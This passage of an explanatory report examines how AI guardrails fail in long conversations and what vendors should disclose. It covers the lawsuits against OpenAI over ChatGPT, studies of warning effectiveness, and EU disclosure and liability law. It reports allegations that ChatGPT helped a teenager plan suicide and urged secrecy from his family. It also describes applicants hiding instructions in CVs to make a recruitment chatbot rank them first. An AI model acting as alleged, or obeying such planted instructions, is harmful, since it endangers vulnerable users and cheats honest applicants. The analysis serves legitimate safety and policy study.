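OpenAI gave more detail that October, when it updated GPT-5. The Decoder reports that the share of responses meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in conversations about emotional dependency. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

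OpenAI also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. This figure relates to the limit OpenAI had disclosed, but its meaning depends on whether OpenAI counted conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contained no bad reply, one in 20 went wrong. If 95% of replies were acceptable and errors were independent, a conversation with 50 sensitive replies would have about a 92% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

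The scores of 95% in long conversations and 91% on suicide-related responses don't establish that conversation length no longer affects the safeguards, because the two tests may have used different prompts. OpenAI could measure the effect of length by placing the same sensitive message after 5, 50 and 200 earlier messages and reporting the failure rate at each point.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually (OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)). This is a related but separate problem, in which a message that looks harmless by itself can be alarming in light of earlier messages.

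### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see the signs. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes two failure-to-warn claims, one under strict liability and one under negligence. According to a law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, they say OpenAI should have warned teenagers and parents about the risks of psychological dependency and harmful replies.

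OpenAI denied liability in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those repeated suggestions would be consistent with the limit OpenAI described, since a model can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous answer later.

The date OpenAI learned of the limit could matter a great deal. In its post, the company said only that it had "learned over time" that long conversations were a problem. If it knew before Adam's death, his parents can ask why it didn't tell users then. If it found out afterwards, they would have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the problem earlier.

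The Raines would also have to prove causation. A notice that appeared only in Adam's chat might have done little for a teenager in crisis. A warning to his parents might have led them to supervise him or keep him off ChatGPT, but it could have reached them only if OpenAI knew who they were or they knew he was using ChatGPT.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence unprompted, or that it could cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. It also alleges fraud through false statements, citing OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

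OpenAI could answer the first allegation by pointing to its August 2025 post, which publicly disclosed that ChatGPT might eventually give an answer that went against its safeguards. Florida could reply that few users read a company's blog, much as the doctors in *Sterling* did not regularly consult the product cards. Teenagers and their parents seem even less likely to read OpenAI's announcements. The post also did not mention addiction or cognitive decline.

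The fraud claim depends on how parents would understand "helps keep teens safe". A parent could reasonably take "by default" to mean that ChatGPT needs no further supervision, although "helps" literally means only that it offers some protection. If OpenAI knew that the protection weakened in long conversations, leaving this out could make the statement a half-truth.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they say some of its guardrails are easy to get around. They also allege that it did not adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged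 ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

These suits rely on state consumer protection laws, so they are closer to the FTC's case against Evolv than to a personal injury claim. Texas filed a similar suit on October 23, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built protections many other AI products lack. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI introduced in August 2026.

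It is fair to say that no safeguard is perfect, and Amer and colleagues proved a version of this for guardrails. A single bad reply therefore does not prove wrongdoing. But imperfection is not a defense against the complaint that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety or kept quiet about a particular weakness, because a company that expects failures can still tell people when they are most likely.

The added protections may well make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, but they came too late to protect Adam Raine. Florida also objects that the parental controls work only if a family links the child's account to a parent's, which OpenAI does not require.

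| Suit | Claims about disclosure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed August 2025 | Failure to warn, in strict liability and negligence | One of a group of coordinated California cases |
| Florida, filed June 2026 | Failure to warn, deceptive practices, fraud | Back in state court after a dispute over where it belonged; Florida has asked for a temporary injunction |
| Eight states, filed October 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, failure to disclose known risks | Complaints filed in eight state courts |

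The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court on July 2, 2026, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Florida asked the state court to halt OpenAI's development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

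### People whom a warning to users would not protect

Some of the people allegedly harmed through ChatGPT never used it. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says the chatbot helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

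Whatever the court decides, telling the gunman that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations would not have protected anyone, and it might have helped him get around them. Disclosing limits helps people who want the safeguards to work, but protecting others from a user who wants them to fail requires better safeguards, or monitoring with someone to act on the alerts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detected plans to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversations and could refer imminent threats to the police.

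### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, so OpenAI could try to defeat the strict liability claims by arguing that ChatGPT is a service or that its replies are speech. The negligence claims do not depend in the same way on how ChatGPT and its replies are classified, because they concern how carefully OpenAI behaved.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, with claims that included defective design and failure to warn.

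Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned alleged defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

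Safeguards are close to Conway's dividing line. OpenAI could argue that the Raines object to the words ChatGPT wrote, while the Raines could argue that they object to a system that failed to stop a dangerous conversation, whatever its words. The Raines' description seems to fit safeguards better, because an engineer can change a filter's threshold or end a chat automatically without taking a position on any idea.

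Conway also allowed claims against Google to proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI. That part of the ruling matters more to a guardrail vendor, because its software also goes into other companies' chatbots. But Garcia alleged that Google had been closely involved in the technology, and a vendor that sells the same filter to thousands of deployers could argue that its role was much smaller.

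*Garcia* is a trial judge's ruling on whether a case could continue, and it does not bind the courts hearing the suits against OpenAI. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The September ruling in Florida's case concerned which court should hear it, not whether ChatGPT is a product. In the Florida State University suit, OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore appears to remain unsettled in the US, while EU legislation expressly counts software as a product.

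### How useful the disclosure was

OpenAI's post was more informative than much of what guardrail vendors publish. It described a condition that weakens the safeguards, explained roughly why, and gave an example that a parent could understand. Microsoft's warning about "edited" images does none of this. Still, OpenAI's post had gaps that would have made it hard to act on.

OpenAI's post disclosing the weakness appeared nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and more than four months after Adam Raine's death. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent cases had made it important to speak sooner. People in distress were already having long conversations with ChatGPT and could have used the information before OpenAI had a fix, though waiting for a fix can be sensible when attackers could exploit a weakness.

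OpenAI disclosed on its website that ChatGPT's safeguards become less reliable as a conversation grows. A notice in the chat window or an email to account holders would have reached far more of the people at risk. OpenAI already showed users reminders to take a break during very long sessions, which were a natural place to add the warning.

The post gave no failure rate and did not define "long", although a conversation of twenty messages calls for very different precautions from one of two thousand. It also did not specify which models had the problem or how much worse they became.

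OpenAI described its own plans but did not tell users what to do. It could have suggested that parents watch for very long chats, or that people in crisis contact a hotline instead of continuing to rely on ChatGPT.

### What another deployer would have needed

OpenAI also sells access to its models, and other companies build chatbots on them. The limit hardly matters to the hardware shop, whose customers ask a question or two about paint, but it could be the most important fact about the model for a company that offers lonely people an AI companion.

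Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in 1% of short conversations about self-harm and 20% of long ones. If 95% of the conversations in the vendor's test are short, the overall failure rate is just under 2%. The companion company, where 60% of the conversations are long, would have a failure rate of 12.4%. It could calculate this if the vendor published separate rates for short and long conversations, but not if the vendor published only the overall rate.

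The company would have needed several other facts that the August 2025 post did not give:

- whether the weakness affects the models sold to developers as well as ChatGPT
- which of ChatGPT's other protections, such as the filter, the break reminders and the human reviewers, come with the model and which the deployer has to build
- how OpenAI tested long conversations, so that the deployer could run the same test on its own chatbot
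- what precautions work, and what they cost.

Precautions are the hardest part for a deployer to work out alone. One option is to end each conversation after 50 messages and start a new one, which should limit the effect of a long history. But the new chat would omit what the user had said about wanting to die, and the model could miss a risk revealed only in the earlier messages. A separate filter that checks each reply in isolation has the same strength and weakness. OpenAI can test such options at a scale few of its customers could match, so it is better placed to recommend one.

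OpenAI might be able to rely on a large, expert deployer to pass a specific warning on to the deployer's users, but it has nobody to do this for ChatGPT itself. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but parents are a poor substitute for a learned intermediary because most know little about how safeguards fail and cannot see the conversations. OpenAI knows how long a chat has become and can put a notice in it. It can also end the chat or strengthen the safeguards, which would protect a user who ignores the notice.

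## Experiments on whether warnings change what people do

OpenAI could put a notice in a long chat, and a filter vendor could print a miss rate beside the threshold control, but neither would protect anyone unless people acted on it. Researchers have tested how web users, doctors, medical students and chatbot users respond to warnings. Some warnings had almost no effect on what people did, while one redesign nearly doubled the share of people who chose the safer option.

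### What has to happen before a warning works

*A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes a warning as a message that travels from a source to a reader through a channel such as a label or an email. To follow the warning, the reader has to notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act. The process can stop at any of these stages.

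If each of the five stages, including the final action, loses 20% of the readers who reach it, only about 33% of all readers act on the warning. Perfectly clear wording would get everyone through the second stage but raise the total only to 41%. If just 10% of readers notice the warning, no wording can get more than 10% to act.

A guardrail vendor's warning may work only if both the deployer and the end user act on it. A diagram in Wogalter et al. (2002) shows safety information passing from a manufacturer to distributors, employers and end users. If a third of shop owners respond to a vendor's warning by putting up a notice, and a third of their customers follow it, the warning changes the behavior of about one customer in nine. If that third of owners instead block questions about mixing chemicals, a third of customers are protected, whether or not they read anything. Vendors should therefore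 prefer to recommend precautions that deployers can take on their own.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

Web browsers show a full-page warning when someone tries to open a site known for spreading malware or for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). They show another, called an SSL warning, when they can't confirm that the connection is private and leads to the real site. Users can usually ignore these warnings and continue.

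*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people clicked through browser security warnings, using 25,405,944 real warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in the spring and early summer of 2013.

| Warning | Ignored in Firefox | Shown in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome | Shown in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 2,163,866 | 23.2% | 6,040,082 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 100,004 | 18.0% | 386,350 |
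| SSL | 33.0% | 10,976 | 70.2% | 16,704,666 |

(The counts cover all versions of each browser. The percentages are for the standard versions, except that the Firefox SSL figure comes from a test version.)

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Laboratory studies had found much lower compliance, with 55% to 80% of participants ignoring a slightly older Firefox SSL warning. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had continued past the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on AI disclaimers could have the same problem, since many use invented tasks with little at stake.

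Chrome users had some reason to ignore SSL warnings. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, but an SSL warning often meant only that somebody had misconfigured a website. Like the nurses who stopped responding to sepsis alerts, users may have learned from false alarms to ignore true ones.

Part of the gap between the browsers comes from counting repeated warnings. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but visited a second site nine times would have ignored one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome.

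Hardly anyone looked for more information about the warnings. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and Akhawe and Felt recorded no clicks at all on Firefox's "Technical Details". Chrome's warnings named the specific problem in the main text, and the share of users who ignored them ranged from 57% for an expired security certificate to 82% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox named the problem only in a second box, after the user had asked to make an exception, and the share who ignored its warnings varied little with the type of problem. A vendor that describes its filter's worst gap only behind a "Learn more" link should expect almost nobody to read the description.

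Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Users of Chrome's experimental nightly version, who are probably more skilled than average, ignored 55% of malware warnings, while users of the standard version ignored 23%. Linux users ignored Firefox's phishing warnings about four times as often as Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer who connects a filter will heed the vendor's warnings better than a shop owner would.

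### A redesign that worked better than its wording

These comparisons can't separate the effect of a warning from differences between the people who use each browser. Google later tried a version of Firefox's SSL warning on Chrome users, and the share who heeded it rose from about 30% to 44%, so design explained only part of the gap between the browsers.

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to write an SSL warning that people would understand. Chrome's old text said that a certificate came from an entity the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards". The change lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

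The new wording disappointed the researchers, who collected 7,537 survey responses comparing it with the text from four browsers. One question asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read your email or give your computer malware. The share who correctly chose email rose from 37.7% with Chrome's old text to 49.2% with the new text, which is about what people would score by guessing. When the survey asked what a hacker might see on a bank's website, only 18% picked bank statements with either text. Most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

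The researchers also ran a randomised experiment on people who were using test versions of Chrome in the ordinary way.

| Wording | Design | Heeded the warning | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

Chance could easily account for the 1.2-point difference between the first two rows, although the button for continuing was slightly larger with the new text, which may have hidden a small benefit. The new design added another 26 points. It made the way back to safety a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

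When Google gave the grey version of the warning to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings, and the effect lasted too long for novelty to be the main explanation.

People can act on a warning without understanding it, which the stage model does not allow for. Chrome users made half of their decisions about SSL warnings in 2.1 seconds or less. Better wording can help only the people who read it, but someone who clicks the blue button, the safe choice, without reading is as safe as someone who understands the whole threat.

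A guardrail vendor could use the same approach on a setup screen that offers to block questions about mixing products. The screen could turn the block on by default, explain why, and put the option to remove it under "Advanced". The Chrome experiment suggests that this would leave far more shops protected.

The vendor would also take on more responsibility, because owners who accept a default leave the decision to the vendor. If the block stops many harmless questions about paint, the vendor is responsible for those false alarms. Felt and colleagues could not tell which of their warnings concerned real attacks, so they could not say how many people the design protected and how many it merely kept from a badly configured site. They also worried that some users would not find the hidden link and switch to another browser instead. A shop owner who can't find how to loosen one block might turn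 off the whole filter. The vendor needs to know both error rates at the default setting before pushing people towards that setting.

### Warnings written for doctors

Warnings can have very little effect even on doctors, who have more training and more time to consider them than someone trying to open a web page.

Cisapride was a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the warning on the label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) compared prescriptions in the year before and the year after at two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme. The share of cisapride patients who should not have had the drug fell from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% at the third.

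In the arthritis drug case, the court faulted Sterling for not writing to all doctors sooner. But after the cisapride letters went out, most of the dangerous prescribing continued. A vendor that emails every deployer about a gap in protection may likewise meet its legal duty without getting most deployers to change their chatbots.

Other drug warnings have had larger effects. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies. Warnings about one specific drug were associated with particularly large drops in its use, and repeated warnings tended to have larger effects, though the effects took time to appear. Advice to monitor patients more closely produced only modest, short-lived increases in monitoring. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to other groups as well.

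Most of this evidence comes from insurance records before and after a warning, so news coverage or a rival drug could explain some of the changes. But the result on monitoring is discouraging for guardrails, because Microsoft and Amazon make the same kind of open-ended request when they tell customers to keep testing their filters. Changing one setting today would take customers much less work.

Deployers may also overreact to a warning. If a vendor announces that its filter is weak in Spanish, some deployers might remove it from their English chatbots, where it works well. The vendor should state in the announcement which uses are unaffected.

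### General caveats about AI

Many chatbots carry a line saying that they can make mistakes. The reader can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a ChatGPT warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. One group also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

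The title overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. Students in both groups seldom took the advice, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious. The cases were also ambiguous, so taking the advice was not necessarily a mistake.

A general caveat did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be wrong about half the time. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

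On the logic questions, people without the reminder switched to the advised answer 66% of the time when the advice was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. The reminder therefore seemed to make people better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. It had no significant effect of this kind on the jars.

The benefit on the logic questions is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), rests on two questions, and was one of many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also asked people not to consult outside sources, so they could not do the recommended checking, and the reminder can only have made them think again.

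In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add. In one of the experiments, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

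Most of these studies recorded only whether people relied on a wrong answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it, so when a caveat failed, nobody could tell at which stage. This would matter to a vendor deciding what to fix, because a more visible caveat would help people who never noticed the original, but not people who doubted the answer and had no way to check it.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that a caveat can backfire by making an AI system look honest. One of the 52 participants said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 to 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer, but 3.12 even for texts without one, so the ratings are not a reliable measure of a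 disclaimer's effect.

### Warnings about a particular weakness

The filter vendor could tell the shop that its product "may miss harmful content", or that it does not look for dangerous advice given by accident. The owner can act on the second statement. Blanchard and colleagues found more promising results for specific information like this. In their experiment across three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

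This evidence is encouraging for limits disclosures, but there is little of it. None of the studies in the review compared how carefully people check error-prone topics with how carefully they check safer ones, so it remains unclear whether people who know a topic is risky check it more carefully.

Making an answer easier to check also seems to help. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that showing sources reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers and increased it on right ones, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader an independent way to check it.

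Chatbots rarely provide that help. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. Nearly 32% of the answers they assessed for sourcing attributed something to a source in general terms, but only 1.33% included a web address. Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly associated with checking. The hardware shop can do better than a general caveat because its customer already has a good source in her hand. It can tell her what to check and where: "Check the label on both bottles before mixing."

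More detail is not always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw only the answers. Others also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step in its reasoning, or each word.

People who saw uncertainty marked on individual words agreed with the model more often. Those who saw it for each step checked less themselves, such as by searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, although the questions may have been too hard for the displays to help.

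One likely reason is that people took the unmarked parts as safe. The uncertainty scores came from the model itself, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. A vendor's table of miss rates could mislead in the same way. If it lists only hate speech, violence and self-harm, a shop owner may assume the filter handles everything else, even though the vendor has never tested it on accidental chemical advice. The vendor should include the important untested categories in the table and label them as untested.

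Publishing a single accuracy figure carries a similar risk. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people relied more on an AI system after learning how accurate it was. That is desirable if the figure applies to the way they use the system. But if the shop decides not to block questions about chemicals because the overall figure is good, and its filter is much less accurate on those questions, customers end up less safe than if the vendor had published no figure.

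Warnings can also appear beside the answer that needs one. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that uses a second AI model to check each exchange with a chatbot. It labels problems such as overconfidence, flattery or possibly invented facts, and highlights the relevant words. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots.

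In the stage model, the tool got people to notice and understand warnings but not reliably to act on them. The tool also misses some problems. When it does, it shows a message that it detected no issues, which would make the user more confident in a bad answer.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure mostly fail. Most people don't read the forms, they say, many of those who do can't use what they read, and each new form leaves people less attention for the others. Simpler forms don't solve the problem, because the decisions themselves are complicated. Lawmakers still like these laws because they cost the government little and leave people free to choose.

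Much of the evidence fits the argument that warnings do little to change what people do. Browser users almost never opened the explanations, letters warning doctors about the drug cisapride barely changed prescribing, and clinicians reportedly ignored the model cards for hospital software. Someone who accepts this argument would want the vendor to spend its money on a better filter rather than on disclosure documents.

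A disclosure can help people who never read it. Few parents or school boards would study a technical report on a weapons scanner, but reporters compared the two versions of Evolv's report and found the knife results that the company had left out. If a guardrail vendor publishes a miss rate, a rival or a researcher can try to reproduce it, and the FTC can ask for the evidence. A vendor that has to publish a 60% miss rate for accidental chemical advice also has a reason to lower it first.

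This reply works only for facts that an outsider can check. Nobody can test the statement that a filter "may not catch all harmful content", so a rule that vendors could satisfy with it would deserve most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism. Outside scrutiny also doesn't help a shop owner who has to choose a setting right away.

Their argument is weaker for a bank's test team than for end users or the five-person shop. A safe default would probably protect shops like that more than a better document would.

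### Testing warnings on deployers

The AI experiments described above tested people who were using a chatbot or judging its answers, but a deployer has a different task. A medical student deciding whether to trust an AI's advice at least has that advice in front of her, while the shop's owner might choose a setting once, on behalf of thousands of customers, and never see a message that the filter missed. So it is uncertain how well these results apply to a business reading a vendor's documentation.

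A vendor that hosts its filter could find out, much as Google did with Chrome. It could randomly assign new deployers whose chatbots discuss chemicals to one of three setup screens:

- a plain statement of the gap, with a link to the full test results
- the same statement with the miss rate and a button that blocks questions about mixing products
- the same information with the block already on and an option to remove it.

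A month later, the vendor would record which deployers had the block turned on. With about 95 deployers shown each screen, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share with the block on.

That figure would not be enough by itself. The vendor should also send the same set of harmful and harmless test messages through each group's settings, to measure how much dangerous advice gets through and how many ordinary questions about paint the block stops. A short quiz would show whether owners understood the gap. This matters because an owner who keeps a default without understanding it may later remove it for a trivial reason.

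Every group in such a test should get an adequate warning. Google included only designs that it expected to improve on the old one, and it would have stopped the experiment if any had made people less safe. A filter vendor could likewise compare several clear notices, without leaving some shops uninformed as a control group.

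## What European and US statutes require suppliers to disclose

Some statutes require software suppliers to describe their products' limits, though they were mostly written with other products in mind. None of the EU and US laws below requires a guardrail vendor to publish a miss rate. A vendor that hosts its filter could test its warnings on deployers, but it doesn't have to. A vendor's duties depend mainly on how its customer uses the guardrail, so it can have detailed duties when its filter is used in one product and almost none when the same filter is used in another.

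Suppose a company sells employers a chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them. Some applicants hide instructions in their CVs, such as white text on a white background telling the chatbot to rank them first, so the company buys a filter that blocks applications containing hidden instructions or abuse. The filter can miss applicants who cheat, and it can also block honest applicants by mistake, who may then lose the job.

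The vendor reports a false alarm rate of 1%. Of every 10,000 honest applicants, 1,000 write in a second language, and the filter wrongly blocks 60 of them, or 6%. It wrongly blocks 40 of the other 9,000, or about 0.4%. Employers with many applicants who write in a second language need to know the 6% figure.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that state its accuracy, including the metrics used, its robustness and its cybersecurity. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect these and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

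Article 13 places this duty on the recruitment company, because it makes the high-risk system. The filter is only a part of that system, so its vendor owes employers nothing under the article. But to write its instructions, the recruitment company may need facts about the filter that only the vendor has.

Article 25(4) deals with this problem by requiring the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the recruitment company needs to comply fully with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded the article.

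Lawmakers did not specify that information. The vendor might offer only its overall error rate of 1% and argue that the recruitment company can test the rest itself. But Article 25(4) binds both companies, so the vendor can't simply refuse to make an agreement, and the recruitment company has more leverage than the hardware shop. The Act also lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms. Terms that called for error rates by language and type of content would prevent many disputes.

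Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. If the recruitment company built its filter with an open-source toolkit such as NeMo Guardrails, it would have no right to the developer's help, but it would still have to write the Article 13 instructions.

A guardrail can itself be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under EU law, such as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. A filter that stops a medical device from recommending a fatal dose could qualify. The hardware shop's filter arguably fits the definition too, but the shop's chatbot is not one of the regulated products, so Articles 13 and 25(4) don't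 apply.

**Customers who change a product's purpose.** The Act's wording on limits is clearest for cases where a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must then help the customer comply, including by "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes". An employer that bought a general chatbot filter and used its scores to reject job applicants could ask the vendor for this information. But the vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough, so many vendors will probably include it.

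The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028, for safety components in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by its date doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore come without Article 13 instructions for years. Replacing its filter might count as a significant change, but a routine update probably would not.

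A new ban on certain AI systems took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It covers systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may still sell a general image generator if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the Digital Omnibus, these can include prompt guardrails and content filters, and should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk.

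The ban applies to the maker of the image generator, not to a vendor that only supplies the filter. But without test results, the maker will struggle to show that the filter works, so a vendor that refuses to provide them may lose the sale.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems before any harm occurs, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation afterwards. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8. A filter already on sale by then stays under the old rules, though a later update that substantially modifies it could bring it under the new ones.

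The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. According to its recitals (explanatory notes), this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. US courts have not settled whether chatbots are products. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a business builds a free, open-source filter of this kind into its own product, the business, not the volunteers who wrote the filter, is responsible for the filter's defects.

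Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the seller presented it, including the instructions. If the product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. When his smoke alarm didn't sound, Albin Laaperi had to argue that Sears should have warned him about it, but a European in his position could cite the failure itself as evidence of a defect.

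This can't mean that every miss makes a filter defective. A failure is one factor among several, and people are presumably not entitled to expect perfection, which Amer and colleagues proved impossible for many policies. Courts will have to decide how many misses are too many, and the answer may differ between a filter for swearing and one for advice about poisons.

Disclosure helps a vendor less under EU product liability law than in a US failure-to-warn case. In the EU, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts look at how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect, and most of the public will never see a vendor's table of miss rates. Honest figures are still worth publishing because a deployer may act on them before anyone gets hurt, and because a vendor that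 advertises total protection encourages people to expect it.

**Who can claim, and for what.** Only individuals have a right to compensation, though someone else, such as an insurer that has paid them, can take over the claim. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
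- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

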